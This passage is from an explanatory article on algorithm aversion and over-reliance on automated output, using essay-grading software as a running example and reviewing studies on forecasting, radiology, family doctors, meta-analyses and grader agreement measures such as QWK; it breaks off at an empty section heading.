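People may also hold algorithms to a stricter standard without expecting them to meet it. In the representative survey reported in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, respondents would accept fewer errors of some kinds, such as overlooking suitable job applicants, from automated systems than from human experts. A teacher could likewise know that grading software makes mistakes and still find them less acceptable than a human grader's.

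### Believing that algorithms cannot learn

A mistake matters less if the person who made it will learn from it. In four of the 2015 studies, participants compared the model with the human forecaster on several abilities, using a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). They thought the human was better at learning from mistakes (average ratings of 3.67 to 3.91) and improving with practice (3.63 to 3.85). They thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes (2.55 to 2.68) and weighing information consistently (2.05 to 2.49).

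Participants thought people were better than the model at detecting exceptions among MBA applicants, but saw no difference when the task was to rank states. Essays are probably more like applicants, since a teacher may expect an unusual but excellent essay to confuse the software. Dietvorst and colleagues asked these questions only to explore possible explanations, and the ratings don't show that such beliefs caused anyone to reject the model.

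Participants' faith in human learning was also misplaced in these experiments. In Study 1, people who practiced alongside the model missed by an average of 26.7 percentiles. The average error for all participants in the paid stage was 26.6, so people apparently learned very little about forecasting MBA success from fifteen rounds of feedback.

In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022, *How to overcome algorithm aversion*) found that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from their mistakes. Pointing out that an algorithm can learn made people more willing to use it.

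In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) let people see an adviser learn. The 452 online participants estimated how many calls a call center would receive on a given day. After eight practice rounds, they made a ninth estimate for money. They then saw an estimate from the adviser, introduced as either an industry expert or prediction software, and could revise their own.

Some participants first encountered the adviser in the paid round, while others saw its estimates and errors throughout practice. In half of the groups that saw the adviser during practice, its error stayed at around 5.5%, and in the other half it fell from 12% in the first round to about 4.5% in the eighth. The table shows the average weight on advice in the paid round.

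| Adviser | Not seen in practice | Seen, no improvement | Seen, steady improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry expert | 58% | 64% | 55% |
| Prediction software | 75% | 40% | 64% |

Participants gave the software much less weight after seeing it make errors without improving, but they kept relying on the expert after seeing identical errors. When the software improved, they gave it about as much weight as the expert. This fits the idea that people assume a person will learn but need to see evidence that software can.

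The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The contrast between the expert's 64% and the software's 40% was only marginally significant, although the overall change in how participants treated the two advisers was significant. Participants also had a simpler reason to rely on the improving software. Its average error over all eight rounds was slightly larger than that of the version that did not improve, but from the fifth round onwards its errors were below that version's average, so there was good reason to trust its ninth estimate more. The same was true of the improving expert, but participants gave the expert's advice no extra weight.

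*Preventing algorithm aversion* reports five studies with 1,167 participants, who used algorithms more in financial or healthcare tasks when the algorithms were labeled "learning". The label could improve decisions if the algorithm is accurate, but it could also make people accept bad advice.

In grading, the belief that software can't learn is sometimes correct. A regression scorer keeps the same weights until somebody refits it. A language model with a fixed prompt won't apply a teacher's correction to the next essay unless the system adds the correction to the prompt or uses it for further training. A colleague may remember the correction, so a teacher could reasonably respond differently to the same mistake from a colleague than from software.

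### Preferring a chance of being exactly right

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) propose in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* that people have diminishing sensitivity to error. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by two feels larger than the difference between one that is off by ten and one that is off by twelve. People who feel this way will take risks for a chance at a perfect answer, because a bad miss feels only a little worse than a moderate one.

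Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, describes the idea with a penalty function, P(e), which gives the dissatisfaction that a person feels about an error of size e. If p(e) is the probability of that error, the expected penalty is:

expected penalty = sum of P(e) × p(e) over all possible errors

Suppose that grading software is one mark off on every essay. A colleague is exactly right on half of the essays and three marks off on the rest. The software's average error is 1 mark and the colleague's is 1.5, so the software is better by that measure. But suppose that the teacher's dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error, which is one form of diminishing sensitivity:

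software: 1 × √1 = 1.00

colleague: ½ × √0 + ½ × √3 = 0.87

This teacher would prefer the colleague, despite the larger average error, because they care more about exact grades than about avoiding large errors. They can make this choice without any false belief about which grader is more accurate.

Dietvorst and Bharti tested their proposal in nine studies with 4,820 participants, several of which are described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* When two models had the same average performance, participants preferred the one with the better chance of a near-perfect forecast, even though it was more likely to make a large error. In other studies, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that followed the best possible strategy. The researchers varied how predictable the outcomes were, and participants were more likely to choose their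 own forecasts when outcomes were less predictable. Even people who recognized that the algorithm was better on average did this, because they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect.

Dietvorst later found signs of diminishing sensitivity in 16 further studies. He suggests several possible causes. People may remember forecasts only as right, almost right or wrong, so all large errors fall into the same category. They may also care about doing better than others, which usually requires a very accurate forecast. Or they may feel that only a near-perfect answer shows mastery of a subject.

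This preference could explain why seeing an algorithm make errors matters. After a run of moderate errors, people may conclude that the algorithm will rarely be exactly right, while still hoping that their own next forecast will be. But the 2015 data don't fit this explanation well. In Study 3b, every group thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. Dietvorst and colleagues had considered in that paper whether people preferred their own forecasts because they believed the opposite, and found no support for it.

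A preference for near-perfect answers could explain some of the choices in Study 1 by participants who had seen only the model's forecasts, but not the choices of those who had also seen their own. The preference might be expected to explain more in this study because MBA applicants' success was much harder to forecast than the outcomes in the airline task. Participants estimated how often each forecaster would come within 5 percentiles of the truth. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts rated themselves slightly higher, at 33% against 28% for the model. Those who had seen both sets put the model at 37% and themselves at 32%, yet most bet on themselves.

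The survey on credit scoring and other decisions also found no sign of diminishing sensitivity, and no link between people's attitude to risk and how many errors they would accept from an algorithm. But it covered only the number of errors, while Dietvorst and Bharti's proposal is about the size of each error. Someone might care about every additional wrong decision and still see little difference between an error of ten points and one of twelve.

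### Judging the unusual method more harshly

Tariq and colleagues propose that people are harder on whichever method is not the established one, and that until recently this has usually been the algorithm. To make a method seem established, they told participants that it had been in use for ten years, that 85% of the field used it and that the system depended on it.

In their admissions scenario, this more than halved the gap between the severity ratings for the algorithm and the human officer. In a second scenario, a person or an algorithm doing quality control had missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers. When human analysts were the usual method, participants rated the algorithm's mistakes 5.36 out of 6 on average and the analyst's 4.68. When algorithms were the usual method, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.93, a gap about two thirds smaller.

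The effect on participants' recommendations was larger. After learning that either a person or an algorithm had made the mistakes, they chose which of the two the organization should use in future. The table shows the share who still recommended the one that had failed.

| Scenario | Usual method | Recommended the person who had failed | Recommended the algorithm that had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
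| Admissions | People | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions | Algorithms | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers | People | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithms | 7% | 31% |

When people were the usual method, participants were far more willing to keep a person who had failed than an algorithm with the same record. Making algorithms the usual method removed this difference in the admissions scenario and reversed it in the loudspeaker scenario. We would not expect such a reversal if participants generally believed that algorithms must be perfect or can't learn.

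Tariq and colleagues acknowledge that favoring the established method may be reasonable. Participants might infer that a method with ten years of use and 85% of the market works well, or that replacing it would be expensive. The researchers did not vary this information separately, so they can't tell whether participants were biased toward the familiar or making a sensible guess about quality and cost. The remaining gap in severity ratings suggests that being unusual accounts for only part of the algorithm's disadvantage.

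### Is losing confidence a mistake?

Losing more confidence in an algorithm than in a person after the same mistake may be the correct response, even though it can look like a double standard. Under Bayes' rule, how much a new observation should change a belief depends on what someone believed beforehand.

In an invented example, a teacher expects grading software to get 2% of essays wrong and a colleague to get 10% wrong. The teacher then checks 20 essays graded by each against agreed benchmark grades and finds three errors in each set.

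A beta distribution is a convenient way to represent a belief about an error rate. Beta(a, b) works as if the teacher had already seen a wrong grades and b right ones, so the expected error rate is a ÷ (a + b). To update it, the teacher adds the new wrong grades to a and the new right ones to b. If the belief about the software is Beta(1, 49) and the belief about the colleague is Beta(10, 90), the new estimates are:

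software: (1 + 3) ÷ (50 + 20) = 4 ÷ 70 = 5.7%

colleague: (10 + 3) ÷ (100 + 20) = 13 ÷ 120 = 10.8%

The software's estimated error rate has almost tripled, while the colleague's has hardly changed. The teacher applied the same rule to both, but someone who measured only the change in confidence might think the teacher had judged the software more harshly. Switching to the colleague would still be a mistake, because the teacher should expect the software to make about half as many errors. With the colleague's record unchanged, switching would have made sense only if the software had made at least seven errors in its 20 essays.

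Two teachers could see the same errors, reason correctly and still make opposite decisions, because the result also depends on how firmly each held the original belief. Beta(1, 49) gives the expectation of 2% as much weight as 50 essays. A teacher who got that figure from a sales brochure might give it the weight of only five essays, which corresponds to Beta(0.1, 4.9). The same three errors would then raise the estimate to 3.1 ÷ 25, or 12.4%, and the colleague would be the better choice.

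Participants in Study 3b correctly lowered their estimate of how often the model would be exactly right, but they were wrong to raise their estimate of its average error above what they had seen. Even these pessimistic estimates favored the model on average, so betting on themselves, as most people who had seen both sets of forecasts did, was a worse mistake than losing confidence in the model.

Dietvorst's later research, as Chicago Booth describes it, suggests that this happens because people treat human judgment as the default and ask whether an algorithm meets their target, when they should ask whether it would do better than a person. In one study, participants who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their goal kept to human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would be more accurate. A teacher who tolerates an error rate of at most 5% would make the same mistake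 by rejecting the software for its 5.7% error rate and going back to a colleague whose rate is 10.8%.

### When one error may mean many

The calculation above treats each essay as a separate chance of error. But software can make the same mistake on every essay with a particular feature, and then one error tells you more about how it will grade other essays. People often seem to think about machines this way. *Algorithm aversion?* describes a common belief that an algorithm's error reveals a fundamental flaw that will recur, whereas a person's error may be a passing slip.

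Suppose the teacher thinks there is a 1% chance that the software has a fault that makes it misgrade every story opening with dialogue. If it has no such fault, it misgrades 2% of these stories. The teacher then finds one wrong grade on a story of this kind. The probability of the fault becomes:

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 34%

A second error on another such story would raise it to 96%. The teacher would then have good reason to distrust the software on all the other stories of this kind, and a count of two errors in a large pile of essays would badly understate the problem.

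This is the best defense of reacting more strongly to a machine's error, but it doesn't apply to every error. The 2015 participants had little reason to suspect a hidden fault. Nobody can forecast a graduate's career precisely from an application, so even a sound model will often be wrong. Most participants who saw both sets of forecasts had also watched the model do better than they did. People can also repeat their errors. A colleague who dislikes informal writing may mark down every student who uses it, and a teacher who blames each low grade on the colleague having a bad day will underestimate how many more such grades there are.

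The argument also limits how far the distrust should spread. If the software misgrades two stories that open with dialogue, the teacher should look closely at the other stories that open that way. A correct grade on one of them would rule out a fault that affects all such stories. The two errors are much weaker evidence about the software's grades for the rest of the class.

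## When do people rely on automated output too little, and when too much?

Too much or too little confidence in grading software does harm only when it leads a teacher to accept a wrong grade or change a correct one. Much of the research on algorithm aversion and appreciation instead measures whether people prefer a human or a machine as the source of a judgment. This preference is easy to confuse with how well people judge the machine's output, because people who dislike machines will probably reject more of it. But they can still accept most of the machine's mistakes, and people who prefer the machine can still overrule it on essays it graded correctly.

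### Which source people prefer

Logg and colleagues measured preference by giving everyone the same advice under one of two labels, algorithm or people, and comparing the weight that each group gave it. (A teacher who moves from a 6 to a 7 after seeing the machine's 8 gives the machine a weight of 0.5.)

Participants gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to other people's on quite different tasks. When they predicted where songs would rank in that week's Billboard chart, the average weights were 0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for people. When they predicted how someone would rate a possible date's looks, humor and company, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues also showed the dating experiment to 119 researchers and offered a chance of a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers wrongly predicted a clear preference for the human advice.

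None of these participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake, so the results are consistent with the 2015 experiments, where people were fairly willing to choose the model until they had seen its errors. The results are less consistent with a general dislike of algorithms.

Three meta-analyses published in 2025 cover the wider literature. They report each result as Cohen's d, the average response to AI minus the average response to a human, divided by the standard deviation of the responses. A negative d means people preferred the human.

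Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). If responses follow a bell curve, the average response to AI would be at about the 42nd percentile of responses to a human. The aversion was strongest toward robots and weaker toward plain algorithms. It was smaller in more realistic studies and has come close to zero in recent years.

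Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, found an average of −0.15 across 287 effect sizes. The effects ranged from −2.04 to 1.53, and half lay between −0.43 and 0.26. Although the average is close to zero, people clearly favored one source or the other in many studies, so it is more useful to know how those studies differ.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, propose that people's preference for AI depends on whether they think it is more capable than people at a task and whether they think the task needs personal treatment. Coders rated tasks on both points across more than 160 studies, which had over 80,000 participants in total. MIT Sloan's summary, *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, reports that people preferred AI only when it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, as in forecasting a product's sales.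 They were reluctant to rely on AI to diagnose skin cancer or recommend films, even though it does these things at least as well as people.

The table comes from a supplementary analysis in which Qin and colleagues split the ratings at the median.

| AI's perceived capability | Perceived need for personal treatment | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | 0.20 |
| Higher | Higher | −0.36 |
| Lower | Higher | −0.40 |
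| Lower | Lower | −0.70 |

The preference for AI in the top row is modest and unreliable. Qin and colleagues estimate that 80% of results for such tasks would fall between −0.26 and 0.66, so some of these tasks would still produce aversion. The ratings also came from coders, not the original studies' participants, who may have seen the tasks differently.

Grading could belong in more than one category. A teacher may regard scoring short factual answers as impersonal work that software does well, but believe a student's personal essay deserves comments from someone who knows the student. Teachers and students may also disagree about how personal a task is. MIT Sloan gives the example of a recruiter who considers résumé screening impersonal while the applicants find it very personal.

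Li and colleagues found that people accepted AI more readily as an adviser than when it acted on its own, and less readily when the task involved moral judgment or private information. Acceptance was much higher when the AI seemed more capable than people, although only 21 of the 287 effect sizes came from such cases. The AI's actual reliability made no detectable difference after the researchers controlled for the other factors. If that is right, people's willingness to use AI depends more on how capable it seems than on how often it is correct.

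The three reviews cover the same body of research and probably include many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. For example, Qin and colleagues' list includes both the 2015 paper and Logg and colleagues' experiments.

### Why a preference cannot show a mistake

A difference in how far teachers revise a grade under two source labels doesn't by itself show a mistake, because how far they should revise it depends on the benchmark grade. Suppose teachers give an essay a 6, then see an 8, and move further toward the 8 when they believe it came from software rather than a colleague. The software label makes their final grades more accurate if the essay deserved an 8 and less accurate if it deserved a 6.

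Algorithm appreciation looks sensible in most of Logg and colleagues' experiments because the advice was good. But in one experiment, the advice was that there was a 12% chance of a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016, and one did so on December 29. Most people who adjusted their estimates toward 12% would have made them less accurate.

A label experiment can reveal a mistake if participants know enough about the advice to judge how much weight it deserves. Logg and colleagues ran one in which 671 people estimated something shown in a picture. Some received the guess of one randomly chosen person, while others received an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people's guesses. Participants should usually give a single stranger's guess the same weight as their own, which is a weight of 0.5. An estimate that pools 314 guesses is so much better than one person's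 that participants should have adopted it outright, giving it a weight of 1.

Participants gave the single person's guess a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.34. This counts as algorithm appreciation, but they underused the algorithm more than the person, falling 0.66 short of the right weight for the algorithm and 0.26 short for the person.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

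To judge whether a teacher relies on a grading tool well, we have to look separately at what the teacher did with the tool's correct grades and with its incorrect ones. Suppose a tool grades 100 essays and matches the benchmark on 85 of them, and a teacher then reviews all 100.

| Tool's grade | Teacher accepts | Teacher rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Wrong | 9 | 6 | 15 |
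| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The teacher relies on the tool both too much and too little, accepting 9 of its 15 wrong grades (60%) and rejecting 10 of its 85 right ones (12%). Comparing the teacher's overall acceptance rate of 84% with the tool's accuracy of 85% would not reveal these mistakes, because the two rates are nearly equal.

Suppose the teacher spoils all ten of the right grades that they reject and corrects all six of the wrong ones. The final number of right grades is:

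75 + 6 = 81

The teacher ends up with four fewer correct grades than the tool produced alone, even assuming that they never replace one wrong grade with another. They have some ability to tell wrong grades from right ones, since they reject 40% of the wrong grades and only 12% of the right ones. But the tool gives so many more right grades than wrong ones that the teacher still rejects more right grades overall.

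A review improves the results only if the teacher fixes more grades than they spoil. How hard this is depends on the tool's accuracy. The next table varies that accuracy for a teacher who always rejects 12% of right grades and 40% of wrong ones.

| Right before review | Right grades spoiled | Wrong grades fixed | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7 | 16 | 69 |
| 85 | 10 | 6 | 81 |
| 95 | 11 | 2 | 86 |

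The same reviewing habits that improve the results of a poor tool worsen the results of a good one. A teacher who learned to check software when it was often wrong could therefore start making its results worse after an upgrade by continuing to work the same way.

Counting grades as right or wrong leaves out the size of the errors. If the ten spoiled grades are each off by one point and the six corrected grades had each been off by three, the review adds 10 points of error and removes 18. Total error falls by 8 points, even though four fewer grades are exactly right. A school has to decide whether it cares more about total error or the number of exactly right grades before it can say whether a teacher's reviews are helping.

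### Using the same tool too little and too much

An experiment with radiologists shows that relying too little and relying too much on automated output can occur together. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays and estimate the probability that each patient had certain conditions. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities and the patient's clinical history. They judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, much like a benchmark grade agreed by trained raters.

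The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but it was an academic algorithm from 2019, so its accuracy is little guide to that of current systems. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. It did improve when they saw the clinical history, which the AI did not use.

The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Confident predictions that a condition was absent made the radiologists more accurate, but uncertain predictions made them less accurate. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure without it and hurt those who had been confident that the condition was absent.

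Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model to see how the radiologists combined the two opinions. It uses odds, meaning the probability of a condition divided by the probability of its absence, and takes logarithms so that separate pieces of evidence can be added:

log odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds without AI)

For someone who used the AI perfectly, b and d would both equal 1, provided that "evidence from the AI" includes only what the AI adds to their own reading. The radiologists' estimated values were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so they gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own opinion. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

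Seeing the AI's predictions sometimes made the radiologists perform worse. Neglect alone cannot explain this, because it would only have reduced the AI's benefit. The researchers' explanation is that the radiologists also treated each prediction as independent of what they had seen, although they and the AI were using the same X-ray.

For example, suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and estimates a 50% chance of the condition, and the AI then estimates 30%. The AI's lower estimate takes the same shadow into account, so the radiologist should probably lower their own. But if they treat the 30% as new evidence, they will raise their estimate, because 30% is above the 10% base rate. Even though the average weights from the model give the AI too little weight, a radiologist using them would be misled by the AI's estimate and go from 50% to about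 59%.

The results fit this account. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities with the AI than without it, although using the prediction correctly would have lowered them on average. The researchers estimate that in 22.5% of assessments, radiologists misjudged whether the AI's prediction should raise or lower their probability.

Teachers and grading software share evidence because both read the same essay. A teacher may be about to take marks off for clumsy grammar when the software gives a low score for the same reason. If the teacher treats that score as separate evidence that the argument is weak, the teacher will mark the essay too low. The teacher also has information the software lacks, such as what the class was asked to practice.

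A Danish experiment also used labels, as Logg and colleagues had, but its design could reveal mistakes. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, gave 372 family doctors descriptions of six imaginary patients with a possible urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the probability of an infection, saw a positive or negative result and then estimated the probability again. One group believed the result came from an AI tool, and the other believed it came from a dipstick, a routine urine test. The researchers told both groups that the result would be positive for 80% of patients with an infection and negative for 60% of those without one.

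A positive result is twice as likely in a patient with an infection as in one without (80% against 40%), so it should double the odds of infection. A negative result is a third as likely (20% against 60%), so it should cut the odds to a third. A doctor who started at a 50% chance of infection should therefore go up to 67% after a positive result or down to 25% after a negative one, whatever the label.

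Doctors moved their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points in response to the dipstick and about 11 in response to the AI. In the AI group, 34.1% moved by less than three points for most of their patients, compared with 6.7% in the dipstick group. The dipstick group's responses were close to correct, so the weaker response to the AI was a mistake. A preference for human judgment can't explain it, since neither source was a person. The more important difference may be that the dipstick was familiar and the AI tool was new.

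Doctors who did use the AI responded to its positive results as strongly as to a positive dipstick, but they gave too little weight to its negative ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors learn in training that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out an infection, and that they had no such rule of thumb for the AI. The error also affected treatment, as doctors were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

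In the second part of the experiment, doctors responded too much to redundant results. They judged three more patients using results from both the AI and the dipstick, which always agreed. The researchers told some doctors that the AI had already taken the dipstick result into account, so the dipstick added no information. These doctors changed their estimates about as much as doctors told that the two results were independent. For comparable patients, doctors prescribed almost twice as many antibiotics after a positive AI result with a redundant positive dipstick as after the AI result alone. However, the increase was from a low base, and the patients were imaginary.

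The doctors and the radiologists therefore both gave the AI's output too little weight as a source and then counted some of the evidence behind it twice.

### Whether people and AI do better together

The most recent large review, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, combines 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

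Both results can be true of the teacher with 100 essays. If that teacher would have graded 75 correctly without help, reaching 81 with the tool is an improvement, but still worse than the tool's 85. A school that only compares the teacher's work before and after introducing the software will not see that the tool alone would have done better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives a real case with the same pattern, from a 2024 review by Vaccaro and the same co-authors. People were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

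The 2024 review, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, also found that people and AI together beat people alone (by 0.64) but not whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the review, the combination beat the better partner by 0.46 when people were better than the AI and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was better. We would expect this if people don't adjust their reviewing enough to the quality of the tool, as in the table of three tools above. When people simply accept or replace an AI's answers and end up less accurate than the AI, they must have spoiled more right answers than they fixed wrong ones.

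The figure of −0.35 needs some caution because it comes from a small and possibly unusual share of the studies, and their results varied widely. Choosing the better of two measured scores also tends to favor the one that benefited from chance, which can exaggerate the shortfall when people and AI are closely matched. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the data, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the 2024 review found a similar pattern in almost entirely different studies, so it is unlikely to be an accident.

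An average shortfall also doesn't show which mistake caused it. If the AI performs better alone, people have rejected too many of its right answers for the number of its errors they fixed. If the person performs better alone, they have let too many of the AI's errors replace their own correct judgments. Researchers can measure how often each mistake happened only if they count the two separately, as in the 100-essay example.

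### What makes each failure more likely

People rely less on an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgment rather than someone else's. Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task from the 2015 experiments, without any practice, and let them choose whose estimate would decide their bonus. Among those whose alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those whose alternative was their own. The two groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, but people were more confident in themselves than in a stranger.

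Professional experience may have a similar effect. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 70 US national security professionals and 301 online participants estimated the stranger's weight and made three forecasts about business and world events. The professionals relied little on advice from either people or an algorithm. Discounting the algorithm's forecasting advice made them less accurate than the online participants. The two groups differed in many ways besides expertise, so experience may not fully explain the result. Still, it suggests that an experienced teacher who ignores the software may also ignore colleagues' advice.

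People are also less likely to use an unfamiliar tool. The Danish doctors who ignored the AI tended to work in clinics that relied more on the telephone and less on email and video. They did not differ noticeably from the others in age, sex or the quality of their prescribing. When Huang and colleagues asked what had influenced them, the doctors who ignored the tool were more likely to mention general distrust or not knowing how it worked, while those who used it were more likely to mention its accuracy or the extra data behind it. These are correlations, and a doctor who had ignored the tool may have come up with a reason afterwards.

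Relying too much on automation has different causes from relying too little. The classic experiments come from aviation research. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked people to do a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed events that it failed to point out (errors of omission), and people without it did better at the same monitoring. Those with the computer also followed a wrong recommendation even though their training and fully accurate instruments contradicted it (errors of commission).

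A teacher makes an error of commission by accepting an automated score of 5 for an essay that plainly deserves an 8. They make an error of omission by missing an essay that needs attention because the software, which usually flags such essays, didn't flag it. Omissions are harder to notice because there is no surprising output to question. As in the flight task, a teacher working through a large pile of essays has a tool that is usually right and other things to do.

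The radiology results also show a risk when software is unsure but still gives a number. The radiologists did worse with predictions in the middle of the range, which they could have taken as a sign to rely on their own reading. A grading system that reports only a score gives teachers even less information about its uncertainty, because a 5 that could easily have been a 7 looks the same as a 5 that the software would give every time.

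It is harder to predict which individuals will make these mistakes. About 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI, but neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis which found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. A teacher's seniority or skill at marking may be a poor guide to whether they will improve on the software's grades. The same teacher could also easily make both mistakes in one evening, overruling correct grades on essays they have strong views about and accepting wrong ones on essays they skim.

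## When a machine's grade differs from a teacher's, which one is wrong?

Participants in the 2015 experiments learned the true answer after each practice forecast, but an essay has no later outcome that reveals its true grade. A teacher who expects an 8 and sees the software give a 5 may therefore mistake a disagreement for an error by the software.

### Choosing a correct mark

Exam boards in England face the same problem when they check their examiners, and *Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, describes how they deal with it. Before marking begins, senior examiners choose some answers and give each a "definitive" mark. The boards then slip these answers into every examiner's pile, typically as about 5% of the total, and compare the examiner's marks with the definitive ones. An examiner whose marks are too far off may get more training or have to stop marking.

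The definitive mark is still somebody's judgment. Rhead and colleagues acknowledge that some answers may have more than one legitimate mark, although the boards record only one. They also note that when most examiners give an answer a different mark, the definitive mark may be wrong.

The choice of benchmark also depends on what the software is for. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper from the English exams regulator Ofqual, Williamson writes that an exam board may want software to predict human marks, to reproduce them along with their flaws, to complement human judgment or to improve on it. Software that improved on human marking would have to disagree with it some of the time. Williamson notes that, according to both researchers and industry guidance, agreement with human marks is not enough to show that a system's marks are valid.

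### Why the two grades differ

A machine's grade can differ from a teacher's because one of the grades is a mistake, one grader is stricter, the two apply different interpretations of the rubric, or the teacher has information about the student that the machine lacks.

A plain mistake is one that anyone could confirm from the answer key or the essay itself. In 2025, a teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some scores on the state's MCAS tests didn't fit the students' essays. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that the automated scorer gave one essay 0 out of 7, and that a district official who reread it gave it a 6. The teacher had no definitive mark to consult, but could tell from the essay that a 0 was wrong. A technical fault had affected about 1,400 of the state's 750,000 essays.

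Grading mistakes in a student's favor can be harder to notice. In *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues checked an older program that looked for six scientific ideas in eighth-graders' essays about roller coasters. In 60 essays, the program was wrong on 91 of 360 checks. In 67 cases it credited an idea the student had left out, and in 24 it missed an idea the student had included. Students revised their essays in response to nearly all the missed ideas but fewer than a quarter of the wrongly credited ones, so the more common error was also more likely to remain.

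People make simple mistakes too. *Towards Trustworthy AutoGrading of Short, Multi-lingual, Multi-type Answers* (Schneider, Richner and Riser, 2022) cites human error rates of 0.5% to 6% on repetitive tasks. The paper's grading software, which predates today's language models, matched teachers' right-or-wrong marks on 86.5% of short answers. In the political science courses that Heinrich and colleagues studied, the only regrade request that had much effect arose because a person made an error copying the model's output into the course website.

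Severity is a grader's tendency to mark lower than other graders across all work. A severe grader may understand the essays and rank them correctly, but give a 5 where others would give a 6.

Graders can also agree on how severe to be and still disagree about what the rubric means. For *Can AI Help Teachers With Grading?*, which predates the current generation of models, Nolan and Vang (2023) asked 16 teachers to score 160 middle-school essays on a scale from 4 to 16. The teachers' average was 7.6 and the software's was 8.8. Part of the difference may have come from how they judged organization. The teachers said the software treated transition words as evidence of good organization, whereas they looked at whether the transitions connected anything. The averages don't show how much of the 1.2-point gap came from this and how much from severity.

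Finally, the teacher may know the student. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) notes that human raters routinely adjust their expectations to facts about the writer. A model without those facts may grade everyone against the standard of an ideal native speaker, which could explain why the models in that study graded the mechanics of writing strictly. The teacher's adjustment makes sense if the grade should reflect a student's progress, but it biases the mark if the grade should reflect only what is on the page, as in most exams.

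### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually report one or more of three measures. Exact agreement is the share of essays that get the same grade from both graders. Correlation shows how closely the two sets of grades rise and fall together, with 1 as the maximum. Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones and compares the result with what chance would produce:

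QWK = 1 − (sum of w × O) ÷ (sum of w × E)

For every possible pair of grades, O is the share of essays that got that pair, and E is the share we would expect if the two graders' grades were unrelated. The weight w is the square of the difference between the two grades. A QWK of 1 means the graders always agree, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance.

Suppose that a teacher and a machine grade five essays, and the machine always gives one point more.

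| Essay | Teacher | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 6 |

The machine puts the essays in exactly the teacher's order, so the correlation is 1. But no grade matches, so exact agreement is 0%. For QWK, the squared difference is 1 on every essay, which makes the top of the fraction 1. Pairing each of the teacher's five grades with each of the machine's five gives an average squared difference of 5, which is the bottom:

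QWK = 1 − 1 ÷ 5 = 0.80

A company selling this software could truthfully advertise a perfect correlation, and a teacher could truthfully complain that it got every grade wrong.

QWK also depends on how much the essays vary in quality. Suppose the teacher had given three 3s and three 4s, and the machine had again added a point to each. The correlation would still be 1 and exact agreement still 0%, but the average squared difference expected from unrelated grades would be only 1.5, so QWK would fall to 0.33. The machine added one point to every grade in both classes, so a low QWK can mean that the students wrote essays of similar quality.

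All three measures would stay the same if we swapped the teacher's and machine's grades, so they show how far apart the graders are but not whether the machine is lenient or the teacher severe.

### How often trained people disagree

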